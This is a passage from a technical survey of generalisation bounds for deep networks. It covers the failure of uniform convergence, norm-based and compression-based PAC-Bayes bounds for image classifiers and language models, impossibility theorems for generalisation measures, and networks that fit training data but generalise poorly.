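The bounds grow because their numerators grow faster than n^(1/2). The product of spectral norms rose in proportion to n, which alone would change the bounds' scaling from n^(−1/2) to n^(1/2). The distance of the weights from their initial values rose at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds divide this distance, layer by layer, by the spectral norm, which grew as about n^0.2 if the five layers contributed equally to the product. The exponents sum to 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7, close to the fitted 0.68.

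Nagarajan and Kolter cite a VC bound, based on parameter count, that is proportional to depth × width / √n and so falls as n grows, whatever the weights are. For these networks it is about 28 at 32,768 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Replacing the parameter count with norms seems to have made the bound larger and caused it to grow with n.

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurement in other settings, with these fitted exponents:

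| Setting | Exponent of the bounds | Exponent of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | +0.68 | −0.43 |
| Same networks, γ set to the median training margin | +0.48 | −0.43 |
| Width 128, batch size 1 | +0.94 | – |
| Width 2,000, batch size 1 | +0.79 | – |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Batch size 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 |

In the last row, where each update uses 32 examples, the bounds fall as data are added, with an exponent about half that of the test error. The evidence that bounds grow with data is therefore limited to deep networks trained with very small batches. The bounds' exponent still differs from the test error's in every setting where both are available. With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

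Part of the growth seems to come from noise in training. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained on the same examples in two different orders, the distance between the resulting weights grew with n about as fast as the distance from initialisation. They also found that all the networks on a straight line between the weights learned from two independent samples had the same test error. Distances that greatly enlarge the bound may therefore have little effect on the error.

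They also checked which step of the proof stops the bound from falling with the test error. A margin bound in effect uses uniform convergence to limit the difference between average margins on training data and on new data. The measured difference fell as n^(−0.33), not much more slowly than the test error. The large discrepancy arises in the next step, where uniform convergence replaces this falling difference with a bound that rises with n.

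### A training set with its noise flipped

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no choice of norm solves the problem. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise z consists of D Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D each, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. It ends with weights 2nu on the signal and y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ on the noise.

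The classifier's output multiplied by the true label is positive when the answer is correct. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product, and the noise contributes an amount that depends on the input. Suppose D = 1,000n.

1. On a new input, the noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. The result is about 4, give or take 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 inputs in 100,000.
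2. On a training example, the weights contain the example's own noise, which contributes about 32. The result is about 36.
3. On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the same term contributes −32. The result is about −28, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore labels almost all new data correctly but misclassifies nearly every example in the flipped training set. The flipped set is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

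Nagarajan and Kolter then consider the most favourable form of uniform convergence. One may first discard any collection of training sets with total probability at most δ. The class contains only the models that training returns on the remaining sets, and the bound is the largest difference between population and empirical risk for any of these models on any of these sets. Discarding a member of every flipped pair would remove half of the probability, so when δ is at most 1/4, some training set and its flipped version both remain. The model trained on the first has a population risk near 0 but an error of 1 on the second, so the bound is close to 1.

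The theorem applies for any ε > 0 when D is at least a constant times the larger of n·log(n/δ) and n·log(1/ε). The true gap is then at most ε with probability 1 − δ, while this tightest bound is at least 1 − ε. Before constants, an ordinary norm bound is also close to 1 for every n. The weights have length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the bound is roughly 5.7 × 6√n / (36√n) ≈ 0.94.

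In a second example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, with batches of 64, and the test error fell as about n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network misclassified all of them. A moved point is only 0.1 away from a training point with the opposite label, and the decision boundary bulges around training points far enough to include it. A new random point is typically more than 1 away from every training point, and at that distance the boundary mostly runs between the spheres. The moved set has the same distribution as the original, so the argument about flipped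 pairs applies again, although here it rests on measurements instead of a proof about training.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small fluctuations around the training data. Their theorem covers only a particular distribution and algorithm. In that setting, it rules out any useful bound that works by showing that empirical and population risk are close in both directions for all models in a class that contains the algorithm's usual outputs. This includes bounds whose value depends on the model, such as norm bounds. The theorem does not apply to training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, or to bounds based on algorithmic stability, which they recommend exploring.

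Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also does not cover one-sided bounds, which only limit how far the population risk can exceed the empirical risk. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. In the flipped-noise example, a model with low population risk has high empirical risk on one sample, but a guarantee of good performance only needs to rule out models with low empirical risk and high population risk. Every model in the pruned class has a population risk of at most ε, and once this is known, a one-sided bound of ε follows trivially. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this objection, answering that existing techniques bound both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one-sided form, are no smaller than the two-sided quantity in their analysis.

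### Repairing uniform convergence

It is tempting to conclude that uniform convergence has nothing left to contribute, but some of its defenders found ways around the theorem. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply it to a surrogate, a second model related to the trained one. They split the gap of the trained model h into three parts, using a surrogate Q:

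gap of h = (risk of h − risk of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h).

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the classifier is wrong only on strings that are the exact opposite of a training string. It almost never errs on new data but misclassifies the opposite of every training string, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training string with random bits and averages over the replacements. On average it has the same risk as the original, so the first part is zero. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, replacing 20 bits of each gives a bound of about 0.014, compared with more than 16,000 when no bits are replaced.

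The method requires finding a suitable surrogate and proving that its risk is close to that of the trained model. In these examples, the proof uses a full description of the data source. The defence shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but it does not provide a bound that someone could compute for an image classifier.

Linear regression offers a more direct repair. Suppose each label is a linear function w*·x plus noise of variance σ², and there are more coordinates than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, including the noise. These are called interpolators, and the shortest is the minimum-norm interpolator. For some data sources, its population risk approaches σ², the lowest possible value, as n grows. Since its training loss is zero, its generalisation gap also approaches σ². A bound on the gap must have exactly the right constant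 to prove that the risk approaches σ², because a bound twice as large would only show that the risk is at most 2σ² in the limit.

Negrea and colleagues prove that two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. Their surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same labels without noise. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) instead restricts the class to models with zero training error. For one regression problem, it proves that ordinary norm bounds cannot show any learning, while norm bounds restricted to this class show that the risk approaches σ². The restriction avoids the flipped-noise argument because a model that fails on the flipped set does not interpolate that set.

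Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to Gaussian inputs in general. If T is the expected squared length of an input, then with high probability every interpolator whose weights have norm at most B satisfies

population risk ≤ (1 + a term that shrinks with n) · B²T/n,

provided that B is at least the norm of w*. When the noise can spread over many more directions than there are examples, the minimum-norm interpolator has norm at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives a risk of about

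(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²,

which approaches σ² if ‖w*‖√(T/n) goes to zero.

For fixed T, the limit on the norm grows as √n, because fitting more noise takes weights with a larger norm. Growing norms ruined the bound for Nagarajan and Kolter's networks, but here the growth makes B²T/n converge to the correct value, so a norm that increases with n does not by itself indicate a bad bound. However, the simple version of the correction term shrinks only as n^(−1/4), which Koehler and colleagues call a sub-optimal rate. The proof also depends on Gaussian inputs and a linear model, and it does not yield a bound with equally accurate constants for deep networks.

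Bartlett and Long also prove a negative result about bounds on the excess risk of the same interpolator. It covers any bound that uses only the learned model, the number of examples n and the confidence level, holds for a broad set of distributions, and does not worsen too quickly as n grows. For any such bound, there are unremarkable distributions where the excess risk falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most values of n the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

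The proof compares two data sources. The first draws its inputs from a finite pool only a constant factor larger than the training set. Many future inputs will therefore repeat training inputs, and on these the model reproduces the noise in the training labels, so its risk is high. The second source never repeats an input, so the noise does almost no harm. Its labels have a matching distribution, which makes the learned models statistically the same as those from the first source. A bound that depends only on the model must be large for the first source, so it is also large for the second.

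This result does not depend on uniform convergence in either direction. Koehler and colleagues explain why it does not contradict theirs. Bartlett and Long rule out bounds that do not use the training error or the noise level, whereas Koehler and colleagues' bound applies only to models with zero training error and limits the generalisation gap rather than the excess risk.

### Ranking trained networks

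A bound that is too high could still help someone choose between two networks if the network with the lower bound usually had the smaller generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for more than 40 complexity measures. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser. They stopped training each network at a fixed cross-entropy loss.

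For each measure they computed Kendall's coefficient,

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs,

which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. A high τ can be misleading, because a measure may merely reflect a setting that also affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in one setting only, and averaged the results. A measure that captured depth perfectly and guessed otherwise would have an overall τ of 0.362, which means ranking 68% of pairs correctly, but an average of only 0.11 within the groups.

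The measure based on the product of spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with higher values tended to generalise better. Many other norm-based measures were also negatively correlated with it, particularly when the training procedure added randomness. This agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that small batches raise the bounds while slightly lowering the error. Sharpness measures, including several derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. They reflect how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

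Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging a measure's results over different kinds of change, because a theory that predicts the effect of width but fails on depth can still have a respectable average. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and scored each measure by its worst error rate on any kind of change. No measure did better than a coin flip. For at least one change to the training settings, each measure was wrong 100% of the time about whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink.

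This is itself a harsh worst-case criterion, since a single bad setting outweighs any number of good ones. The breakdown by type of change is more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. None reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures predicted them correctly in a large share of settings. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. The success with training set size is compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's results, since their bounds also fell with n when the batch size was 32.

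Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a measure can work in one family of experiments and fail in another. A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that separates the training data with a margin of at least 1. The length of that vector gives a valid bound on the risk, and the bound may even be accurate. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training changes the norm without changing any prediction, so the norm is a by-product of the data and the training rule, not a cause of good generalisation. Its relationship to the error can break when the data or the training rule changes.

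*Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, in that they depend on incidental details of training. It scores this fragility on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with three architectures. A measure that compares two norms of each layer, the spectral norm and the root of the summed squared weights, has a median score of 0.165, but ranges from 0.09 to 0.41 depending on the dataset and architecture. The parameter count always scores zero because training does not change it. It therefore cannot reflect any effect of training, so a low score alone does not make a measure useful.

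### Limits on any measure

Better measures might still exist, but Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that none can be accurate for every combination of algorithm and distribution when the class is rich compared with the training set. The reason is easiest to see with an algorithm built around the measure.

1. Take any valid bound computed from the training set and the learned model. Let one algorithm choose, among all models with no training errors, the one with the lowest bound.
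2. If the class is too rich for anyone to learn from n examples, this algorithm has a high population risk for many possible labelling rules. The bound must be at least as high as that risk.
3. The true labelling rule also makes no training errors, so its bound is no lower than that of the chosen model.
4. A second algorithm that happened to return the true rule would make no errors at all, yet its bound would be just as high.

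In the quantitative version of the theorem, if the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, any estimate of the risk computed from the training set and the model is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. Networks with a million weights can have a VC dimension of 10.9 million, so the theorem covers them for training sets of up to about 5.4 million examples. But the 49% is a share of all the combinations in the proof, most of which are nothing like gradient descent on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers, but they include the spectral bound.

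Taking the algorithm into account helps, but it does not always allow an accurate estimate of risk. Consider parity functions, which label each input by whether a certain subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm that can learn some of these functions returns one that fits the training set perfectly. Its risk is 0 if that is the true function, and 1/2 if the true function is a different one that agrees with it on the training set. If the data fit both cases, the best single estimate is 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 either way. Gastpar and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error for an algorithm that learns enough parity functions. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the two possible risks are 0 and 10/11, and the unavoidable error rises to about 0.45.

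These theorems do not apply to error measured on a held-out test set, though this gives little insight into why the model generalises. For bounds that do not use a test set, Gastpar and colleagues recommend assumptions about both the algorithm and the distribution.

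## Bounds computed for compressed networks, from MNIST to language models

The finite-class bound gives every model the same share of the failure probability δ. With PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds, the user decides in advance which models get larger shares, and the bound is low if training then finds one of those models. Most known bounds that beat random guessing for deep networks come from this approach.

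### A prior over models

A prior P gives each model h a weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. If model h gets the share δ·P(h) of the failure probability, the total is still at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ).

With equal weights, log 1/P(h) equals log|H|, and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. The bound holds for any prior P chosen without looking at the training data, even if P is not a correct belief. A poor choice only makes the bound higher.

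File compression gives a useful prior. If each model is encoded as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior P(h). The penalty log 1/P(h) is then the length times log 2, or about 0.69 per bit. The architecture and the decompression program add nothing to the penalty, because they were fixed before training.

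A sharper version of the bound replaces the square root with a relative entropy. For a network with training error q, it gives the largest p that satisfies

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (log 1/P(h) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

When q is zero, the left side is log(1/(1 − p)). With 50,000 examples, the bound then guarantees an error of at most 10% if the compressed network is no larger than about 950 bytes, compared with 180 bytes under the square-root formula.

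Random labels can be used to test this version. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes a penalty of about 50,000 × log 10, or 21 kilobytes, by the same count of labellings as for the finite-class bound. The formula becomes log(1/(1 − p)) ≈ log 10, which gives p ≈ 90%, the error rate of random guessing. For true labels, it gives a lower p if the trained network compresses to a smaller size.

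PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a distribution Q over models, which may depend on the data. The penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is smaller than the penalty for a single model when many neighbouring models work equally well. Suppose the prior P for one network weight is uniform over an interval of length 2, and any value in a stretch of length 1/8 works equally well. If Q is uniform over that stretch, the penalty is log 16, or 4 bits, instead of the 32 bits needed to write down one exact value. However, the bound limits only the average error of networks drawn from Q.

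### Image classifiers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this saving to obtain the first bounds better than guessing for networks with many more weights than training examples. They started from the weights stochastic gradient descent found on a two-class version of MNIST and gave each weight its own level of Gaussian noise. They then used gradient descent to minimise the bound, adjusting both the weights and the noise levels. More noise can lower the KL penalty, but too much raises the training error.

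The bounds on error were between 16% and 22%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error on held-out data was at most about 3%. The bounds apply to a network that draws new random weights for each prediction, not to the network that ordinary training produced.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard compression software instead. They took MobileNet, a small convolutional network, set 67% of its weights to zero and rounded the rest to a short list of values. They then reduced the compressed size from 452 to 350 kibibytes by accounting for the remaining weights' tolerance to noise. The noisy, compressed network had a training error of 35%. On ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the square-root formula gives 0.35 + 0.88, which exceeds 1. The sharper formula gives 96.5%, which matches the published bound.

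That is 3.4 points better than guessing among 1,000 classes, but the pruned network's validation error was 40%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error could fit into 30 kibibytes, the bound would be close to its test error. With the sharper formula, the bound would be about 32%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks compressible during training. They wrote the D weights as

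θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P here is a fixed random matrix, and w has far fewer than D entries. Training changes only w. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the description needs only the rounded entries of w and a few settings. More entries allow a better fit but lengthen the description, and Lotfi and colleagues chose the number that gave the lowest bound.

| Data | Network the bound applies to | Bound on error | Measured error | Guessing |
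|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | Random weights (Dziugaite and Roy) | 16–22% | about 3% | 50% |
| MNIST | Compressed, with noise (Zhou and colleagues) | 46% | about 1% | 90% |
| ImageNet | Compressed, with noise (Zhou and colleagues) | 96.5% | about 40% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Trained in a subspace and rounded (Lotfi and colleagues) | 11.6% | about 1% | 90% |

The two measured errors of 1% come from a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). On harder datasets, the 2022 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues were 58.2% for CIFAR-10, 94.6% for CIFAR-100 and 93.5% for ImageNet. An ordinary, uncompressed network misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

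Lotfi and colleagues also report much lower bounds, including 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet, using a data-dependent prior. They trained the prior on one part of the training set and computed the bound on the rest. They show that testing the prior alone on the remaining examples, with Hoeffding's inequality, gives about as good a bound. A low value therefore mostly reflects a check on held-out data, and they consider the higher, data-independent bounds more informative about generalisation.

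### Documents and tokens

Language models add two difficulties. The first is that their loss has no upper limit, since a model that gives the correct token a probability near zero has an enormous loss. The standard remedy mixes the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens,

(1 − α)·model's probability + α/V,

which keeps the loss below log(V/α). The other difficulty is that the tokens in a text depend on one another, so they are not n independent examples.

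In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) treated each document as one example. This leaves few examples relative to the number of weights, so the bound requires extreme compression. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in a small subspace of its weights and obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The bound was fairly close to the network's measured validation loss of 10.53 bits.

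But the compressed network predicted text poorly. Its loss of 10.53 bits means it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,500, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. GPT-2 trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20, but its bound was vacuous at 70.76 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report that larger models get better bounds, but the improvement is small, with a bound of 12.01 bits at 849 million parameters. The bound on the share of wrong first guesses was 96.4% for the smallest model and 96.5% for the largest.

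In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) increased the number of examples by counting each token as one. Their bound limits the model's expected loss on a newly drawn next token, averaged over all positions in the training text, with the text before each position held fixed. For example, after "for lunch I had a", the training text may continue with "sandwich" and the new draw may be "salad". The tokens need not be independent, because the bound uses an inequality for martingales (sums whose next step has mean zero given the past) instead of Hoeffding's.

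With 1.2 trillion tokens, compression to about two bits per weight was enough to give bounds for the openly available LLaMA2 models:

| Model, rounded to 2 bits per weight | Bound, bits per token |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 |

These models write good text, and ordinary rounding software compressed them after training. The larger models had lower training loss but higher bounds, because the penalty in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of compressed size to number of tokens. On the same data, a model ten times larger has a penalty about three times as high, which outweighs its better fit.

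To test whether such bounds show only that a model has learned word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best chain's bound was 10.5 bits, and longer contexts made the bound worse because the chain had to store more counts. The bound was 7.6 bits for GPT-2 with rounded weights and its full context.

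### Compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for language models of increasing size, with the ratio of parameters N to training tokens D held fixed. They used checkpoints from Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and chose those with N/D close to 1/20, the compute-optimal ratio under the refitted Chinchilla law.

For a model stored at b bits per weight, the complexity is

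C = (N/D)·b·log 2,

plus a negligible term for the failure probability. This is the amount of stored information per training token, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Their theorem bounds the expected token loss of a rounded and smoothed copy of the model:

expected loss ≤ training loss of the original + C·log V + √(2C) + Σ√C + quantisation gap.

Σ, the loss variation, measures how far individual token losses deviate from their expected value under the model's predictions. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. Earlier token-level bounds had a leading term of order √C·log V. Finzi and colleagues reduced it to C·log V with an inequality that uses the measured spread of the losses.

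Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 and three bits per weight, so C is about 1/9.

| Term | Value in nats | As compute-optimal models grow |
|---|---|---|
| C·log V | 1.22 | Constant |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 | Constant |
| Loss variation, Σ√C | 0.03 | Falls towards a floor |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 | Falls |

The bound on the generalisation gap totals about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of around 2 nats, it guarantees a loss below about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. The bound is clearly informative, but the true gap is probably tiny. Finzi and colleagues describe the gap for models trained for few passes over the data as extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss.

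The dominant term stays constant because it depends only on N/D, the bits per weight and the vocabulary, and compute-optimal scaling keeps the first of these fixed. The experiments used four bits per weight, for which the two constant terms add up to about 2.0 nats at every size. Only the small terms fall. The measured loss variation followed

Σ = 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54),

which gives about 0.75 at 70 million parameters and 0.31 at 7 billion. (The worked example assumes 0.1, below the floor of this fit, but using 0.31 would add only 0.07 nats to the total.) Over that range, the loss-variation term falls by about 0.17 nats.

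The bound on the gap therefore moves in the right direction, but at fixed bits per weight it levels off near 2 nats. The published curve of the whole bound runs roughly parallel to the training loss, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the bound includes the training loss.

### Counting information by the loss curve

The constant term would fall if larger models needed fewer bits per weight. Some compression methods work better on larger models, but the effect was weak with the method Finzi and colleagues used. They therefore estimated the information in a model without compressing it, using prequential coding, which transmits a dataset while a model learns from it.

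1. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models and the same random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first token using the model's predictions. A token with probability p costs log 1/p nats.
3. Both sides train on that token in the same way, so their models remain identical.
4. They continue to the last token. The receiver then has the whole dataset and the trained model.

The message length is the sum of the losses on each token just before training on it, or the area under the loss curve. Someone who already had the trained model could encode the data at its final loss. The difference is an estimate of the information that training put into the model:

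information in model ≈ Σₖ (loss at token k − final loss).

The fitted scaling law supplies the loss curve. Its constant and model-size terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving only B/D^β. Summing B/k^β over D tokens gives about B·D^(1−β)/(1 − β), and subtracting D·B/D^β leaves

B·β/(1 − β)·D^(1−β).

With β = 0.37, the information grows as D^0.63. Ten times the data increases the information by a factor of only 4.3, so the complexity per token falls by a factor of 2.3. Finzi and colleagues fitted the information from the Pythia loss curves as 6 × 10⁵·N^0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent.

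For the Pythia models, this estimate is higher than counting four bits per weight. The two estimates would be equal at 20 to 30 billion parameters if the fit holds that far. As D grows, the smoothing term √(2C) dominates the new bound, so the gap shrinks as D^(−β/2) and halving it takes about 42 times the data. Finzi and colleagues speculate that better handling of the unbounded loss could restore D^(−β), the rate in the scaling law.

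The estimate is not a strict upper bound on the information in the model. It subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final model, but a more efficient code might use the same model to encode the data in fewer bits. The model would then contain more information than estimated. Because of this gap, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, the falling curve is less rigorous than the bound based on stored bits.

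The argument also can't explain why loss follows the scaling law, as Finzi and colleagues concede. The law is one of its premises, and the same steps applied to a loss curve with β = 0.1 would give information growing as D^0.9. At least in a single pass through the data, each loss in the sum comes from a token the model had not yet trained on, so the loss curve already measures performance on new tokens. The argument adds a link between that performance and the final model's gap.

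All these token-level bounds also cover only contexts that appear in the training text. A long context usually occurs only once, so the bounds don't cover most of the contexts in a new document. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often uncertain even in a known context, so a model cannot do well on new draws of the next token by memorising. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But larger GPT-2 models do better on both measures, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate highly with accuracy.

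### Does compression explain generalisation?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of all the work by Lotfi and Finzi described here, takes the view that classical theory needed a better prior rather than a replacement. Their joint papers support this view. A network's ability to fit random labels makes bounds that count the whole class uninformative, but a huge class can still have a useful bound if the prior gives most of its weight to simple models and one of those fits the data. Networks trained on natural data are in fact highly compressible.

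Experiments also support the link between compression and generalisation. In the 2022 experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 raised the bound, while pretraining on other images lowered it. Building rotational symmetry into a network lowered the bound on rotated digits. Each change affects generalisation in the corresponding direction, and the bound reflects this through how far the network can be compressed. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern with random labels. Even networks that had memorised random labels could lose half their weights without damage, but with heavier pruning, training accuracy fell faster the more labels were random. They conclude from their bounds that the link between compression and generalisation has real explanatory power. Lotfi and colleagues go further, writing that compression alone is enough to explain many properties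 of generalisation.

*Position* argues that a low bound need not identify the right cause. Ordinary networks have almost no training error, but their compressed versions may have a lot, in which case the bound partly measures the quality of the compression scheme. The paper also reports that the KL penalty in the 2022 bounds hardly changes with the number of training examples. If the penalty is constant, the gap term in the square-root formula falls as n^(−1/2) on both easy and hard datasets, so its slope doesn't depend on the dataset. Some PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem. One based on marginal likelihood, the probability that networks drawn from the prior fit the training labels, ranked three datasets correctly and reproduced the trends in their slopes.

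The explanation is also incomplete because someone has to compress a network to find out that it is compressible. The theorem then guarantees a low error, but it does not predict that gradient descent will find such a network. In their document-level work, Lotfi and colleagues say it is unclear what makes larger models more compressible. Wilson's position is therefore a good answer to the claim that large networks contradict statistical learning theory, but it does not fully explain why training succeeds, because it leaves open why trained networks are compressible.

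### Guarantees for unmodified networks

Most of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomised copy of the network, which may behave differently from the original. Than and Phan (2025) bound the error of the trained network itself in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a term computed from these counts. For 30 ImageNet networks, with regions placed at random, the bound is between 40% and 56%, while the test errors are between 12% and 30%.

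The added term does not depend on the network, so it is 36.65 points for both a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer. The theorem's stated conditions also cover the Inception V3 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with random labels. The images and their counts are the same, so the added term is too. The network's training error was 4.8%, which would give a bound of about 41%. Its test error was 99.9%, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The proof probably fails where it replaces the trained model with a fixed one, even though the trained model was fitted to the examples.

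Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, take a sounder route through a surrogate that is easier to certify. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires images that neither model trained on, but the images don't need labels. For a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the best bound was 17.4%. Its surrogate was trained on a random subset of the data and then given an ordinary held-out test on the remaining labelled examples.

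A compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35.1%, but this too relied mainly on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half of the training set and computed the bound on examples from the other half. The part they then had to describe took only about 30 bytes, and they note that it improved the pretrained network marginally, if at all. Using 10,000 labelled test images would directly bound the original network's error at about 6.6%.

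Their inequality is more useful for checking how much compression raises a model's error. For two language models trained to classify product reviews, they showed that rounding the weights to four bits each raises the error by at most about 2 points. The rounded models were still too large for a compression bound to guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

Göring and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 12.4%; its test error is 4.3%. They split the training set into five parts and train additional networks, each on all but one part. They then classify each image in the omitted part by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of three quantities: the vote's error, the vote's disagreement with the network whose layer it uses, and that network's disagreement with the one trained on all the data. They measure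 the last quantity on the standard test images, without using the labels.

Göring and colleagues place their method in the tradition of held-out testing. They could have measured the additional network's error directly on the omitted part of the training data. Using nearest neighbours instead raises the bound but helps to locate a failure. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound was 99.3% against a test error of 37.1%, and all three quantities were large. The vote was wrong on 43.7% of images, and leaving out a fifth of the training data changed 35.4% of the network's predictions.

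## Networks with equal training error and unequal test error

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds a network that generalises rather than one of the many others that fit the data equally well. If training error is the share of misclassified training examples, every network with 100% training accuracy is an empirical risk minimiser. A network built with Zhang and colleagues' memorising construction can use 122,352 weights to fit any labelling of 60,000 small colour photographs. Some setting of those weights therefore labels all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly.

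Researchers call networks with the lowest possible training loss global minima. They call these minima good if the networks do well on new data and bad if they don't. A bound that gives the same value for every network with zero training error must be at least as high as the population risk of the worst one. How much that matters in practice depends on how bad the worst networks are and whether training reaches them.

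### Starting from memorised labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made ordinary training reach minima that generalise poorly by changing only the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original images with their true labels. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the true labels, starting from ordinary random weights.

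The plain version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) used no data augmentation, weight decay or momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, memorised start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
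| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

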